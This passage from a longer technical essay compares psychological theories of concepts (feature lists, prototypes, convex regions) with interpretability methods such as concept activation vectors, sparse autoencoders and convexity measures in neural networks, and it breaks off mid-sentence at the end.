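If BIRD takes this form in a model, an interpretability method should return a list of discrete features, such as wings, feathers and eggs, with the salience of each. It should also return the rule for comparing two lists, including the weights on shared features and on the features unique to each list. Researchers could not predict from a list alone whether the model treats a penguin as more similar to a robin than a robin is to a penguin. The method should also specify the context for each salience value, because "has feathers" helps distinguish birds from other animals but not from one another. Engineers have built neural-network layers that compute the contrast model directly, but in an ordinary network a researcher would have to infer the rule from how the output changes when features are added or removed.

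It is also unclear what should count as one feature. *On the similarity of features* argues that people recognise features by similarity in the first place. The wings of a robin and a penguin count as the same feature only if they are similar enough, so similarity cannot be explained entirely by matching features. Tversky acknowledged that every test of his assumptions is also a test of the features the experimenter has chosen.

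A flat list of features may also lose the relations between them. Markman and Gentner (1993), in *Splitting the Differences*, argue that people line up the parts of two things before they count matches. Once someone has matched a robin's wings with a penguin's, they can compare flying with swimming as a difference in how the birds use corresponding parts. In contrast, a penguin living in a colony and a bicycle having a chain are unrelated facts. If people's concepts work this way, a method that returned only a set of active features would not show which feature goes with which part.

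## The form of concept that current interpretability tools assume

Few interpretability tools came out of psychology, but most assume a format for concepts that resembles one of the four proposals or a simplified version of one.

### Half-spaces, regions and stored parts

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced the concept activation vector, or CAV. A researcher picks a concept such as STRIPES, supplies pictures with and without stripes, and trains a linear probe to separate the model's activations for the two sets. The CAV is the probe's weight vector w, which is perpendicular to the flat boundary between the sets and points towards the striped side. The researcher can then check whether moving an activation slightly along w raises the model's probability for "zebra".

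This method treats a concept as a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. Half-spaces are convex, so they meet Gärdenfors's criterion, but they have no center where a best example could lie. An activation a thousand times further along w counts as more striped.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) pointed out in *Concept Activation Regions* that a network could separate striped animals from plain ones and still have no CAV for stripes. Suppose its activations for tigers are at (1, 1), zebras at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A line can separate any one species from the other three. But no line can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows, because the point (0, 0) is halfway between tigers and zebras and also halfway between lions and cows, so it would have to be on both sides of the line.

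They replaced the wall with a comparison of densities. Given N activations h<sub>n</sub><sup>+</sup> with the concept, N activations h<sub>n</sub><sup>−</sup> without it, and a function κ that is larger for closer points, the density at h is

$$\rho(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(h,h_n^+) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\kappa(h,h_n^-)$$

and the concept activation region, or CAR, is roughly where ρ is positive. This is nearly the exemplar model: an activation counts as striped if its summed similarity to the striped cases exceeds its summed similarity to the plain ones. (In practice they fit a support vector classifier, which does much the same with fewer of the examples.) However, the researcher supplies the cases, 200 of each kind in most of the experiments, so a good fit doesn't show that the network itself stores any.

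Crabbé and van der Schaar tested CARs and CAVs on networks that classify handwritten digits, heartbeats and birds. With each method, they scored how strongly each class is associated with each concept, and compared the scores with how often people had found the concept in that class. The correlations were 1.00, 0.99 and 0.86 for CARs, and 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for CAVs. The comparison favours CARs a little, because the CAV score measures whether a concept would raise the probability of a class, not how often it occurs there. But CARs also recognised concepts in new examples more accurately, especially in the later layers.

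This is evidence against half-spaces, though not much evidence for exemplars, since a flexible boundary can fit many shapes. It isn't evidence against convexity either. In the stripes example, the strip where x and y differ by less than 1 contains the tigers and zebras but not the lions or cows. This strip is convex, but it has two flat boundaries, so it isn't a half-space. Sometimes one flat boundary is enough. Crabbé and van der Schaar also used flat boundaries on a network that predicts deaths from prostate cancer, and these identified each of five cancer grades with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy.

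Chen, Li and colleagues built a format into the network instead in *This Looks Like That* (2018). Their network, ProtoPNet, compares patches of a picture with learned parts and adds up the evidence for each class. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) explains that training pulls each picture towards at least one of these parts and pushes it away from the parts of other classes. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that ProtoPNet was about as accurate as ordinary networks on photographs of 200 bird species. It could also justify its answers by, for example, matching a bird's head and wing bars to those of a clay-colored sparrow.

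The parts called prototypes in ProtoPNet are closer to exemplars, because each one is a patch from a real training picture. Summing over the parts also resembles using a list of features. ProtoPNet's accuracy shows that a network can recognise birds this way if its design forces it to, but it is little evidence of how networks without that design recognise them.

Later work still mostly represents concepts as directions. Concept bottleneck models still use human labels, since they must predict labelled concepts before giving an answer, while SAEs use no labels. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, show that both learn a set of directions and combine them with nonnegative weights. The two methods differ in how they choose the directions.

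### Which activations switch on a dictionary entry

SAEs come in several types, which researchers often treat as interchangeable. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, argue that each type can find only concepts arranged in a particular way. An SAE's encoder first computes a list of scores v = W<sup>T</sup>x + b from the activation x. It then replaces v with the nearest list in some permitted set S:

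$$\Pi_S(v) = \underset{\pi \in S}{\arg\min}\ \|\pi - v\|_2^2$$

This step is called a projection, and the permitted set S depends on the type of SAE. In a ReLU SAE, the standard kind, S contains every list without negative numbers. A TopK SAE further restricts S to lists with at most k entries above zero. If v = (3, −1, 2, 0.5), the ReLU code is (3, 0, 2, 0.5) and the TopK code with k = 2 is (3, 0, 2, 0). A JumpReLU SAE sets an entry to zero unless its score passes a threshold. Hindupur and colleagues show that JumpReLU is the sum of two such projections, each slightly shifted.

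They then ask which activations switch on a given entry. Neuroscientists call the stimuli that make a neuron respond its receptive field, and the equivalent for entry i is

$$F_i = \{x : z_i(x) > 0\}$$

For a ReLU SAE, the receptive field is the half-space w<sub>i</sub>·x + b<sub>i</sub> > 0, as in the CAV method. For a JumpReLU SAE, it is also a half-space, but with a shifted boundary. In a TopK SAE, an entry is active if its score is among the k highest. Leaving biases aside, multiplying x by a positive number scales every score equally and keeps their order. Whether x is in the receptive field therefore depends only on its direction from the origin, and the field is a union of polyhedral cones with their tips at the origin.

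An SAE entry can respond to a single concept only if its receptive field can enclose that concept and nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs therefore assume that a hyperplane can separate each concept from the others. TopK SAEs assume that concepts lie at different angles. Because they use the same number of entries for every input, they also assume that all concepts have the same number of dimensions.

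Hindupur and colleagues built another SAE, SpaDE, to avoid these assumptions. It learns a set of points w<sub>i</sub>, which they call prototypes, and computes the code from the squared distances to them:

$$z = \text{sparsemax}(-\lambda d), \qquad d_i = \|x - w_i\|_2^2$$

Sparsemax projects its input onto lists of nonnegative numbers that sum to 1. With λ = 1 and squared distances of 1, 1.4 and 4, the code is (0.7, 0.3, 0). With squared distances of 0.2, 2.6 and 5, it is (1, 0, 0), so the code for an activation close to one prototype uses that prototype alone. Replacing sparsemax with an exponential rule would give the prototype model's choice rule, with λ as its γ. Unlike that rule, sparsemax gives distant prototypes a weight of exactly zero. Several prototypes can cover one concept, as in SUSTAIN.

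| SAE | Receptive field of an entry | How concepts must differ | Can concepts have different numbers of dimensions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | half-space | a flat wall separates them | yes |
| JumpReLU | half-space | a flat wall separates them | yes |
| TopK | union of pyramids | by angle | no |
| SpaDE | union of flat-sided pieces near a prototype | by Euclidean distance | yes |

### Tests on data that break the assumptions

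Hindupur and colleagues tested separability with six round clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, with their centres alternately 1 and 3 units from it. The inner centres lie inside the triangle formed by the outer ones, so any half-plane that contains an inner centre also contains at least one outer centre.

They scored entries by F1, which combines precision (how many of the points that activate the entry belong to the cluster) with recall (how many of the cluster's points activate it). F1 is 1 only if both are perfect. The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had entries that scored 1 for an outer cluster, but none that scored above 0.5 for an inner one. A single line could score at most about 0.67 on an inner cluster, by including one outer cluster with it. TopK did rather poorly on both clusters, and SpaDE's best entries scored 1 on both. Yet all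 four SAEs had similar reconstruction errors. The inner clusters are round and therefore convex. ReLU failed on them because a half-space is too restrictive a kind of convex region.

The second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, spanning 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. The other SAEs used more entries for the higher-dimensional clusters and reached 80 per cent for nearly all of them at most settings.

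They also tested the methods on real activations. In a small language model trained on sentences from an artificial grammar, SpaDE had entries that matched parts of speech perfectly, while ReLU and JumpReLU scored lower. In DINOv2, with photographs from ten classes, SpaDE's entries were the most specific for every class and perfectly specific for four, including French horns and tench, a fish.

The tests on artificial clusters are convincing because Hindupur and colleagues knew which assumption they had broken. Their tests on real activations are weaker because they inferred from the low ReLU scores that the concepts were not linearly separable. Each word in their grammar also has only one part of speech, and each photograph only one class, which suits SpaDE because it is based on distances. SpaDE may do worse where many concepts occur together. Bhalla and colleagues trained a SpaDE model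 on Llama 3.1 8B, and it explained only about 62 per cent of the variance, while the SAEs they kept for their main experiments explained more than 85 per cent.

### Directions and points

Bhalla and colleagues divide these methods into two families. Both rebuild an activation as a weighted sum of dictionary entries, but they put different limits on the weights:

$$\text{directions: } z_i \ge 0,\ \|D_i\| = 1 \qquad\qquad \text{points: } z_i \ge 0,\ \textstyle\sum_i z_i = 1$$

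If dictionary entries are treated as directions, they can reconstruct any activation in a cone, which contains 10x whenever it contains x. If they are treated as points, they can reconstruct only activations in their convex hull, which is bounded. For example, when the entries are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and the convex hull is the line segment between the two points.

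A concept therefore means something different in each family. If BIRD is a direction, an activation can always contain more of it, but if BIRD is a point, its weight cannot exceed 1, where the activation is the BIRD point itself. Fel and colleagues describe how this affects steering, in which a researcher changes an activation to influence the output. If the concept is a point, pushing along a direction brings the activation closer to it at first and then carries it past. Steering towards the point itself avoids this.

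Most SAEs and the linear representation hypothesis belong to the first family. SpaDE and k-means clustering belong to the second. K-means, an older method, gives one entry a weight of 1 and all the others 0, which is the nearest-prototype rule applied to activations. The second family is therefore closer to prototype theory. It is also closer to Gärdenfors's theory, because the hull of a few points is a bounded convex region.

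Points have a serious disadvantage when concepts combine. Suppose the activation for a red robin is the sum of an animal part and a colour part. For ten animals and ten colours, 20 directions are enough, but a hull that contains all the sums may need 100 corners, one for each combination. Bhalla and colleagues prove a related result for when the two parts lie in perpendicular subspaces. If every colour part has a length of at least δ, and the points lie within ε of real activations, then each point is at least δ − ε away from any pure animal part. With δ = 2 and ε = 0.1, no point can be closer than 1.9 to ROBIN on its own. This may partly explain why SpaDE did badly on Llama, whose activations combine many concepts. One solution is to give each group of concepts its own hull and add the results, as in Fel and colleagues' Minkowski hypothesis for DINOv2.

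### Directions made from real activations

Another method uses points to choose the directions. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) tried to fix the problem that training the same SAE twice can produce very different dictionaries. They measured how similar two dictionaries were by matching their entries as well as possible and averaging the cosine similarity of the pairs, so identical dictionaries score 1. TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 scored only 0.54.

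In an archetypal sparse autoencoder (SAE), each dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations, so it lies inside their convex hull. In practice, each entry is a weighted average of 32,000 cluster centres, and a relaxed version lets entries move slightly outside the hull. The relaxed version scored 0.93 for stability and explained 89.3 per cent of the variance, compared with 89.5 per cent for TopK.

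The entries of archetypal SAEs also matched the directions that image classifiers use for their classes more closely than TopK entries did. With the largest dictionaries, the average match was 0.50 to 0.62, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for TopK. In another test, the researchers made collages of four objects from a set of 9 to 20 and looked for an entry that detected each object. Archetypal SAEs were right about 95 per cent of the time and TopK about 82 per cent. Always answering "absent" would be right 56 to 80 per cent of the time, so the gap is larger than it looks.

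Each entry is now an average of real cases, much like a prototype, but the SAE still uses it as a direction. The weights in a reconstruction do not have to add up to 1, so the reconstructions fill a cone. Archetypal SAEs therefore change where the directions come from but not the format of a concept. Their stability across runs is useful, but it isn't evidence that the entries are right, since any strict enough constraint will produce it. The entries' match with the classifiers' own directions is better evidence.

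### Concepts as sets of inputs

Researchers usually name an SAE entry from the inputs that activate it, not from its direction. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this practice into a theory that defines both human concepts and SAE entries as sets of inputs.

In the stripes example, two ReLU entries could define the two edges of the strip. Entry 1 is active when x − y < 1, which is true for tigers, zebras and cows. Entry 2 is active when y − x < 1, which is true for tigers, zebras and lions. Neither entry seems to stand for anything in particular, but only the striped animals activate both.

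Zhang and colleagues define two operations. For a set of inputs C, f(C) is the set of entries that are active on every member of C. For a set of entries M, g(M) is the set of inputs on which every entry in M is active. The two are linked by the rule

$$C \subseteq g(M) \iff M \subseteq f(C)$$

Applying f and then g gives the smallest set containing C that the entries can pick out. For the striped animals, f gives entries 1 and 2, and g then gives exactly the tigers and zebras. For tigers alone, the result is again tigers and zebras, so this dictionary cannot distinguish TIGER from STRIPED. For lions, f gives entry 2, and g gives tigers, zebras and lions. All such sets, ordered by inclusion, form a structure called a concept lattice.

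In this small lattice, LION is above STRIPED, as if striped animals were a kind of lion. Zhang and colleagues found similar false hierarchies in SAEs trained on overlapping clusters whose labels had no hierarchy. On average, an inner cluster's set covered 92 to 95 per cent of its outer neighbour, but the outer neighbour's set covered only 70 to 73 per cent of the inner cluster.

The lattice is close to Tversky's format because it represents each input by a set of active features, so f applied to two inputs gives the features they share. The coverage figures have the form of Tversky's ratio model with α = 1 and β = 0, except that they count inputs instead of features. But the lattice has no salience, no weights that change with the task and no rule for judging similarity. The asymmetry comes from the positions of the clusters, whereas Tversky attributed it to how people compare things.

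In one respect, the lattice is closer to the classical theory of definitions. The entries in f(C) are conditions that every member of C meets, and when the match is exact, they are also jointly sufficient. A concept like Rosch and Mervis's FRUIT, whose least typical members had no attributes in common, would have an empty f(C). Some concepts in Zhang and colleagues' sparsest dictionaries did have an empty f(C).

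The lattice also connects to Gärdenfors's theory, because in a ReLU SAE a list of features and a convex region can describe the same concept. The region where several ReLU entries are all active is an intersection of half-spaces and therefore convex. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of inputs, some combination of ReLU entries can exactly pick out a concept if and only if no non-member lies inside the concept's convex hull. A single entry can do so only if the convex hulls of the members and non-members do not overlap. STRIPED meets the first condition but not the second.

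Combining entries helps in practice too. For an artificial cluster surrounded by others, F1 rose from 0.41 with one ReLU entry to 0.89 with seven. For photographs of tench, it rose from 0.45 with one entry to 0.77 with five.

The match with human concepts is much worse in a language model. Zhang and colleagues examined 36 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, using tokens grouped by their first letters. For each letter, they took the narrowest entry that was active on at least 70 per cent of that letter's tokens. Only 5 per cent of these entries matched the letter. The entry for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", and seemed to represent something like "a b near the start". The human categories are perfectly nested, since every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s", but the entries preserved the nesting in only 0.8 per cent of 58,104 such pairs. The mismatch is more in content than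 in format, because the SAEs' sets of tokens often made some sense but differed from the sets that people had labelled.

### Whether the directions show that concepts are directions

An SAE returns directions whatever the activations look like, so finding interpretable directions with one does not show that concepts are directions. For example, if activations are spread evenly around a circle, as in a smoothed-out version of the days of the week, a dictionary of four directions (right, up, left and down) can reconstruct them perfectly. The code is also sparse, because each point is a weighted sum of at most two of the directions. Turning all four directions by 30 degrees leaves the reconstruction perfect and the average penalty on the code unchanged, so the original four have no special connection to the circle.

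Rocchi and colleagues also argue in general terms that reconstruction error cannot identify the right dictionary, because many dictionaries can rebuild the same activations equally well. They cite a finding that random dictionaries can get similar scores on automatic tests of interpretability. They propose checking whether a few SAE entries can be combined to recover the directions of a concept bottleneck model. This checks whether an SAE has found concepts that people care about, but it cannot test what format concepts take, because the SAE and the concept bottleneck model both represent concepts as directions.

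Bhalla and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of SAEs. If the reconstruction is good, the SAE must have preserved the geometry of the activations, whatever units it uses. For a reconstruction x̂ that is always within ε of x, the triangle inequality gives

$$\big|\,\|\hat x - \hat y\| - \|x-y\|\,\big| \le 2\varepsilon$$

Distances between activations therefore stay almost unchanged, and so do any clusters, regions or curves. Bhalla and colleagues also found evidence for this when they compared different SAEs trained on Llama. The directions in the dictionaries matched poorly, but the codes for activations that represented a single concept, such as colour, had very similar geometry.

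The reply is sound within limits, but reconstructions are less exact than it may suggest. An SAE that explains 88 per cent of the variance leaves 12 per cent unexplained, so its typical error is √0.12, or about 35 per cent, of an activation's typical distance from the mean. A concept that accounts for little of the variance could disappear from the reconstruction. The reply also applies to the code as a whole, but most researchers interpret one entry at a time. If the geometry is what the code preserves, they should look for concepts in the joint activity of many entries, where a concept could be a region or a cluster as easily as a direction.

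## Whether concept regions in models are convex

A researcher can test whether a model's concept of a cat is a convex region by taking two activations that the model classifies as cats and checking whether it also classifies the activations between them as cats. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, turned this test into two measures and applied them to networks for images, sound, text and movement. The hypothesis that concepts are convex regions comes from Gärdenfors, whose evidence in humans is mostly about perceptual categories, such as the colours, tastes and vowels mentioned in *Spaces in the Brain*.

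### Straight lines and shortest paths

The Euclidean measure closely follows the definition of convexity. For a given layer and category, the researchers collect the activations of inputs that the network assigns to the category. For many pairs of these activations, they place ten evenly spaced points on the straight line between the two and feed each point into the remaining layers. A pair's score is the share of points that the network still assigns to the category, and the category's score is the average over the pairs.

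The activations on that line may not come from any real picture, so the network's outputs there may not mean much. The graph measure uses only activations from real pictures. The researchers link each activation to its ten nearest neighbours, set each link's length to the distance between the two activations, and find the shortest path between two members of a category. The score is the share of activations between the two endpoints that belong to the category. For example, a path between two cats that passes through three other cats and a dog scores 0.75. Two directly linked members score 1, and two members with no path between them score 0.

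Either measure can give a higher score than the other. A category shaped like a horseshoe can get a perfect graph score because the shortest path follows the bend, even though straight lines between its ends leave the category. For concepts that lie along curves, such as the days of the week, the graph measure may be fairer. A category in two distant clusters can get a perfect Euclidean score if the network assigns the empty gap between them to that category, but its graph score will be low if no path joins the clusters.

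Stretching activation space along one axis keeps convex regions convex, as does any invertible linear map followed by a shift. But stretching can change which activations are nearest neighbours, so it can change the graph score. That score is certain to stay the same only if the change scales all distances by the same factor.

### Scores on five kinds of data

Tětková and colleagues measured networks trained on unlabelled data, before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on labelled examples. A network trained without labels has no categories of its own, so they trained a linear layer on its last activations, left the rest of the network unchanged, and used that layer's predictions as the labels throughout.

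| Data | Network | Categories | Graph score with random labels | Accuracy before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | data2vec | 1,000 | 0.13% | 47%, 84% |
| Wrist movements | ResNet | 4 | 25% | 72%, 77% |
| Spoken digits | wav2vec 2.0 | 10 | 9% | 64%, 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | RoBERTa | 20 | 5% | 60%, 69% |
| Blood cells | I-JEPA | 8 | 13% | 85%, 94% |

If the labels are random, each stop on a path has about a 1 in C chance of belonging to the right category, where C is the number of categories. The graph scores were well above this baseline for all five kinds of data and generally rose with fine-tuning. For blood cells, the graph score levelled off at 78.4 per cent before fine-tuning and 98.9 per cent after.

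The Euclidean scores are harder to judge because the researchers report random baselines only for the graph measure. Even a badly shaped region can score well above one in C, because points near either end of a line are close to a real member of the category and will usually keep its label. The score for wrist movements was already about 80 per cent at the first layer the researchers measured, but this may not mean that the region is close to convex.

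### Convexity and later learning

Gärdenfors argued that convexity helps people learn a concept from a few examples. Tětková and colleagues looked for a similar benefit in neural networks by correlating each category's convexity before fine-tuning with its recall afterwards (the share of its members that the fine-tuned network recognised). The correlation was 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity.

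The supplement to the published version of *On convex decision regions in deep network representations* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.265 between graph convexity and accuracy across the 1,000 image categories, so convexity accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in accuracy. The figure was 12 per cent for newsgroup posts, 18 per cent for blood cells and 69 per cent for wrist movements, though there were only four categories of wrist movement. It was 1 per cent for spoken digits, where accuracy was so close to perfect that it hardly varied.

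Combining all five kinds of data gives 27 per cent. However, the kinds of data differ in their number of categories, which affects the graph score, and in how hard they are to learn. Some of the combined relationship could come from those differences.

Lars Kai Hansen, who led the study, said that convexity "might be a fundamental property that emerges naturally as machines learn" (quoted in Jensen, 2025, an article for the Technical University of Denmark). He also suggested using convexity to indicate how well a model will learn a particular task. The image results support a link between convexity and learning, but it is too weak to infer much about any one category. The results also don't show that convexity improves learning, since a category whose members look alike might be both more convex and easier to learn.

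### What a softmax layer guarantees

Part of the finding would hold for any network of this kind, whatever it had learned. The last layer of a classifier computes a score for each category k from the activation z, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$a_k(z) = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad p_k(z) = \frac{e^{a_k(z)}}{\sum_j e^{a_j(z)}}$$

The softmax denominator is the same for every category and the exponential preserves order, so the category with the highest score also has the highest probability. Tětková and colleagues use this to prove that the region where a category has the highest probability is always convex, because it is the same cell that a linear probe would produce. Shuffling the labels before training the last layer would change the regions, but they would all still be convex.

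The perfect Euclidean scores at the last layer are therefore not evidence about learning. This is also true before fine-tuning, because the labels come from a linear layer that the researchers added.

The theorem doesn't cover earlier layers, because the layers after them can bend the boundaries. Deep networks can represent regions of almost any shape, including ones in several pieces. But the theorem probably has some bearing on the layers just before the last. If those layers act almost linearly on a category's activations, a convex region at the end corresponds to a nearly convex region a few layers earlier. We should therefore expect the network's design to produce some of the rise in the Euclidean score towards the end, which makes high scores in the early and middle layers better evidence.

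The graph scores provide information that the theorem doesn't. They stayed below 100 per cent at the last layer, sometimes by a lot, even though every region there is convex. Tětková and colleagues suggest that some categories consist of separate clusters within one convex region. In the newsgroup data, some topics are also so closely related that the shortest path between two posts on one topic runs through posts on another. The graph measure depends on where the data lie, whereas the Euclidean measure depends on where the network's boundaries are. The two scores had a correlation of 0.57 across categories.

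But a high graph score may mean little more than that a category's members are close together and far from everything else. In a test reported in the published supplement, the researchers grouped the same activations with 24 clustering procedures and scored the results. Graph convexity had a correlation of 0.86 with the silhouette coefficient, a standard measure of how compact and well separated clusters are. The clusters in prototype theory would score high on both measures, so the graph score cannot distinguish Gärdenfors's account from Rosch's.

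### From pixels to the last layer

The regions that image classifiers assign to a category are mostly not convex in pixel space, which makes it more surprising to find convex regions inside a network. In *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, Swaminathan and Akgün (2026) took sets of four pictures that a network assigned to the same category and filled in a surface between them made of weighted averages of the four. If the region were convex, the whole surface would belong to the category, so any point outside the category is a counterexample. Across six image classifiers, only 6.5 to 41.5 per cent of these surfaces passed a check of sample points without any correction.

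Swaminathan and Akgün then tried to bend each surface so that it stayed inside the category while its outer edge stayed in place. They succeeded with all 6,000 surfaces, at the resolution they tested. This suggests that the regions have no holes for a loop to get caught around, which is a weaker property than convexity, since a crescent has no holes but isn't convex. In a smaller comparison, they succeeded with all 2,000 surfaces in trained networks but only 877 of 1,520 in networks with random weights. They had adjusted the random networks' scores so that these networks would use more than one category. Training seems to produce simpler regions even in pixel space, and the later layers then make them more convex.

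### Categories that people drew up

The studies so far used the networks' own predictions as labels, but *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks* (Dorszewski, Tětková et al., 2024) used 27 broad categories of natural objects that people had drawn up, with 100 photographs of each. No layer is trained to separate these categories, so the softmax theorem does not guarantee that they are convex.

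Dorszewski and colleagues measured graph convexity in base and large versions of three image models, ViT, BEiT and data2vec. Random labels would score about 4 per cent. Before fine-tuning, the models scored between 20 and 59 per cent at the last layer, and both versions of BEiT scored lowest. Convexity rose through the first half of every model, then levelled off or fell in the models that had not been fine-tuned. BEiT and data2vec learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, and the researchers suggest that their later layers return to the details needed for that task. A researcher who looked only at the last layer could therefore miss the layers where the categories are most convex.

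They also tested whether convexity goes with human-like similarity. People had picked the odd one out from sets of three pictures, and the researchers counted how often a model's activations gave the same answer. Chance agreement is 33 per cent, and people agree with one another 67 per cent of the time. In the first half of each model's layers, convexity and agreement with people rose together. Fine-tuning raised convexity by an average of 27 percentage points over all six models, but raised agreement by less than one. In the large version of BEiT, convexity at the last layer rose from 20.2 to 71.7 per cent, while agreement fell from 37.0 to 36.3 per cent. Human categories can therefore become much more convex in a model with little change in how closely its similarity judgments match people's.

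The researchers also tried the reverse, applying a linear map and a shift fitted to people's choices. Before fine-tuning, this raised agreement by about 14 points and graph convexity by about 3. If the map is invertible, it can't have changed whether any region is convex in the ordinary sense, so the gain in graph convexity must come from a change in which pictures are neighbours.

### Signs of more than sparse directions in DINOv2

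Fel and colleagues came to convex regions by testing whether the 32,000 directions of their archetypal SAE for DINOv2 behaved as the linear representation hypothesis predicts. If a model packs in as many separate concepts as possible, their directions should be spread out and nearly perpendicular. They found more overlap than in a random dictionary, with groups of directions pointing roughly the same way. Some pairs pointed in almost exactly opposite ways, and many of these stood for opposites such as white and black shirts. These pairs look more like the two ends of a quality dimension than two unrelated concepts.

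Three entries in the codes were active across the whole dataset, so the codes weren't entirely sparse either. These entries indicated whether a patch was on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the picture. The patches of any single picture also lay close to a low-dimensional, connected surface. This connectedness remained after the researchers removed position information, so it wasn't due only to neighbouring patches having similar positions.

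The overlap among the directions is the weakest of these signs. The SAE's entries are averages of real activations, so they tend to share what the activations have in common. Fel and colleagues note that activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which would lead an SAE to crowd its entries in those directions. The surfaces within pictures are better evidence because they don't depend on the SAE's dictionary.

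### Activations as sums of convex mixtures

To account for these signs, Fel and colleagues proposed the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It starts from a large set of points in activation space called archetypes, such as a rabbit, the colour brown or a fluffy texture. The archetypes come in groups, or tiles. Within one tile T<sub>i</sub>, the model can form any weighted average of the archetypes, so the possible results fill their convex hull P<sub>i</sub>. An activation x is the sum of one such average from each of a small set S of active tiles:

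$$\mathcal{X} = P_1 \oplus \cdots \oplus P_m, \qquad x = \sum_{i \in S}\,\sum_{j \in T_i} z_j a_j, \qquad z_j \ge 0,\quad \sum_{j \in T_i} z_j = 1$$

The a<sub>j</sub> are the archetypes and the z<sub>j</sub> are their weights. The symbol ⊕ stands for the Minkowski sum, which is the set of all points formed by adding one point from each set. For example, the Minkowski sum of a horizontal and a vertical line segment is a rectangle. A model might represent a patch of rabbit fur as the sum of one point from the animal set, one from the colour set and one from the texture set.

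This gives a definite sense in which concepts are convex. If two activations use the same tiles and RABBIT has at least half the weight in the animal tile in both, then it also has at least half at their midpoint, where each weight is the average of the two. If the activations use different tiles, their midpoint may not be a permitted activation. For example, if one has a colour part and the other has a depth part, the weights in the colour and depth tiles would each add up to half at the midpoint, but the weights in an active tile have to add up to 1. The hypothesis therefore predicts a convex region for each combination of tiles, but the union of these regions need not be convex.

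Fel and colleagues' main theoretical argument comes from attention, the operation that lets a transformer such as DINOv2 combine information from different patches. Each attention head gives every patch a weight α<sub>j</sub> and returns the weighted average of a list of vectors v<sub>j</sub>, one per patch, called values. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and add up to 1, which puts the average inside the convex hull of the values. A matrix W<sub>h</sub> then transforms the output of head h, and the layer adds up the results:

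$$y = \sum_h W_h \sum_j \alpha_{h,j}\, v_{h,j}$$

The matrix moves the corners of each hull but does not change the weights, so the total y lies in the Minkowski sum of the hulls, one per head.

Like the softmax theorem, this is true of a transformer with random weights. It also doesn't establish the hypothesis, because the values are computed from each picture's own patches, so each picture has its own hulls with corners in different places. The hypothesis requires archetypes that stay the same across pictures. DINOv2's training gives some independent reason to expect fixed archetypes, since it compares pictures and patches with two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes.

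### Three tests of the hypothesis

In one of three tests they call preliminary, Fel and colleagues moved in a straight line from one patch's activation to another's and found that the line soon left the area where real activations lie. The shortest path through a graph of neighbouring activations stayed close to that area. They take this to support the Minkowski sum, but the support is doubtful because a Minkowski sum of convex sets is itself convex, so a straight line between two of its points never leaves it. The result fits only if real activations fill a small part of the sum, or if different patches use different tiles. The path through the graph is made of real activations, so it would be expected to stay near them whether or not the Minkowski sum is right.

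Another test compared the SAE with archetypal analysis, which reconstructs activations as weighted averages of a few archetypes. This is equivalent to the hypothesis with a single tile. With as few as ten archetypes per picture, archetypal analysis had a lower reconstruction error than the SAE. This shows that the patches of one picture fit inside a simple hull. However, the comparison favors archetypal analysis, because it could choose new archetypes for every picture while the SAE had to use one dictionary for all of them.

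In the third test, Fel and colleagues looked at which archetypes the reconstructions used together and found blocks, as expected if archetypes come in tiles. However, they had first sorted the archetypes by cluster, which tends to bring out blocks in any data with some structure. They acknowledge that several other geometries could produce all three results. They present the hypothesis, which is based on a single model, as a refinement of the linear one, not a refutation.

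### Whether activations reveal the parts

Even if the hypothesis is correct, a researcher cannot in general work out the tiles from a layer's activations alone. Fel and colleagues prove this and illustrate it with a rectangle. The rectangle is the sum of a horizontal and a vertical segment, but it is also the sum of the vertical segment and two shorter horizontal ones, and there are infinitely many ways to divide the horizontal segment in two.

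The number of concepts is uncertain too. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles, one upside down, but it is also the sum of three line segments. Someone who saw only the hexagon could not tell whether the model has two tiles with three archetypes each or three tiles with two archetypes each.

Fel and colleagues suggest looking at how the layer produced its activations. If each head corresponds to one tile, the attention weights directly show how much each value contributed. The hypothesis predicts that the blocks of archetypes line up with the heads, which researchers can't check from the final activations alone.

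### Separated clusters and other possible counterexamples

Suppose a model represents penguins and robins in two separate clusters, with bats between them. If it classifies the bats as bats, its BIRD region is not convex at that layer. If the gap were empty and the model still classified points inside it as birds, the region could be convex. If it classified those points as something else, that would be only weak evidence against convexity, because the model may never produce such activations in practice.

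Some categories seem to form separate clusters. In two-dimensional plots of the wrist-movement data, Tětková and colleagues saw categories split into several pieces at the first layer and become more unified in later layers. Such plots can exaggerate gaps, but the low graph scores in some networks also suggest that parts of a category are disconnected. It remains unclear how often members of another category lie between these parts.

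One test of convexity is whether any non-member lies inside the convex hull of a category's members, which is the condition that Zhang and colleagues derived for combinations of SAE entries. With the usual amounts of data, almost any category would pass. The hull of fifty activations has at most 49 dimensions, so in a 768-dimensional space another activation would have to land exactly on it to count as a violation. Passing is therefore almost no evidence for convexity, although a failure would be strong evidence against it.

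A better approach would be to look for the clusters first. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes a method that divides a language model's activation space into many local regions, each with its own centre and a few directions in which activations vary. Each region k has a covariance matrix

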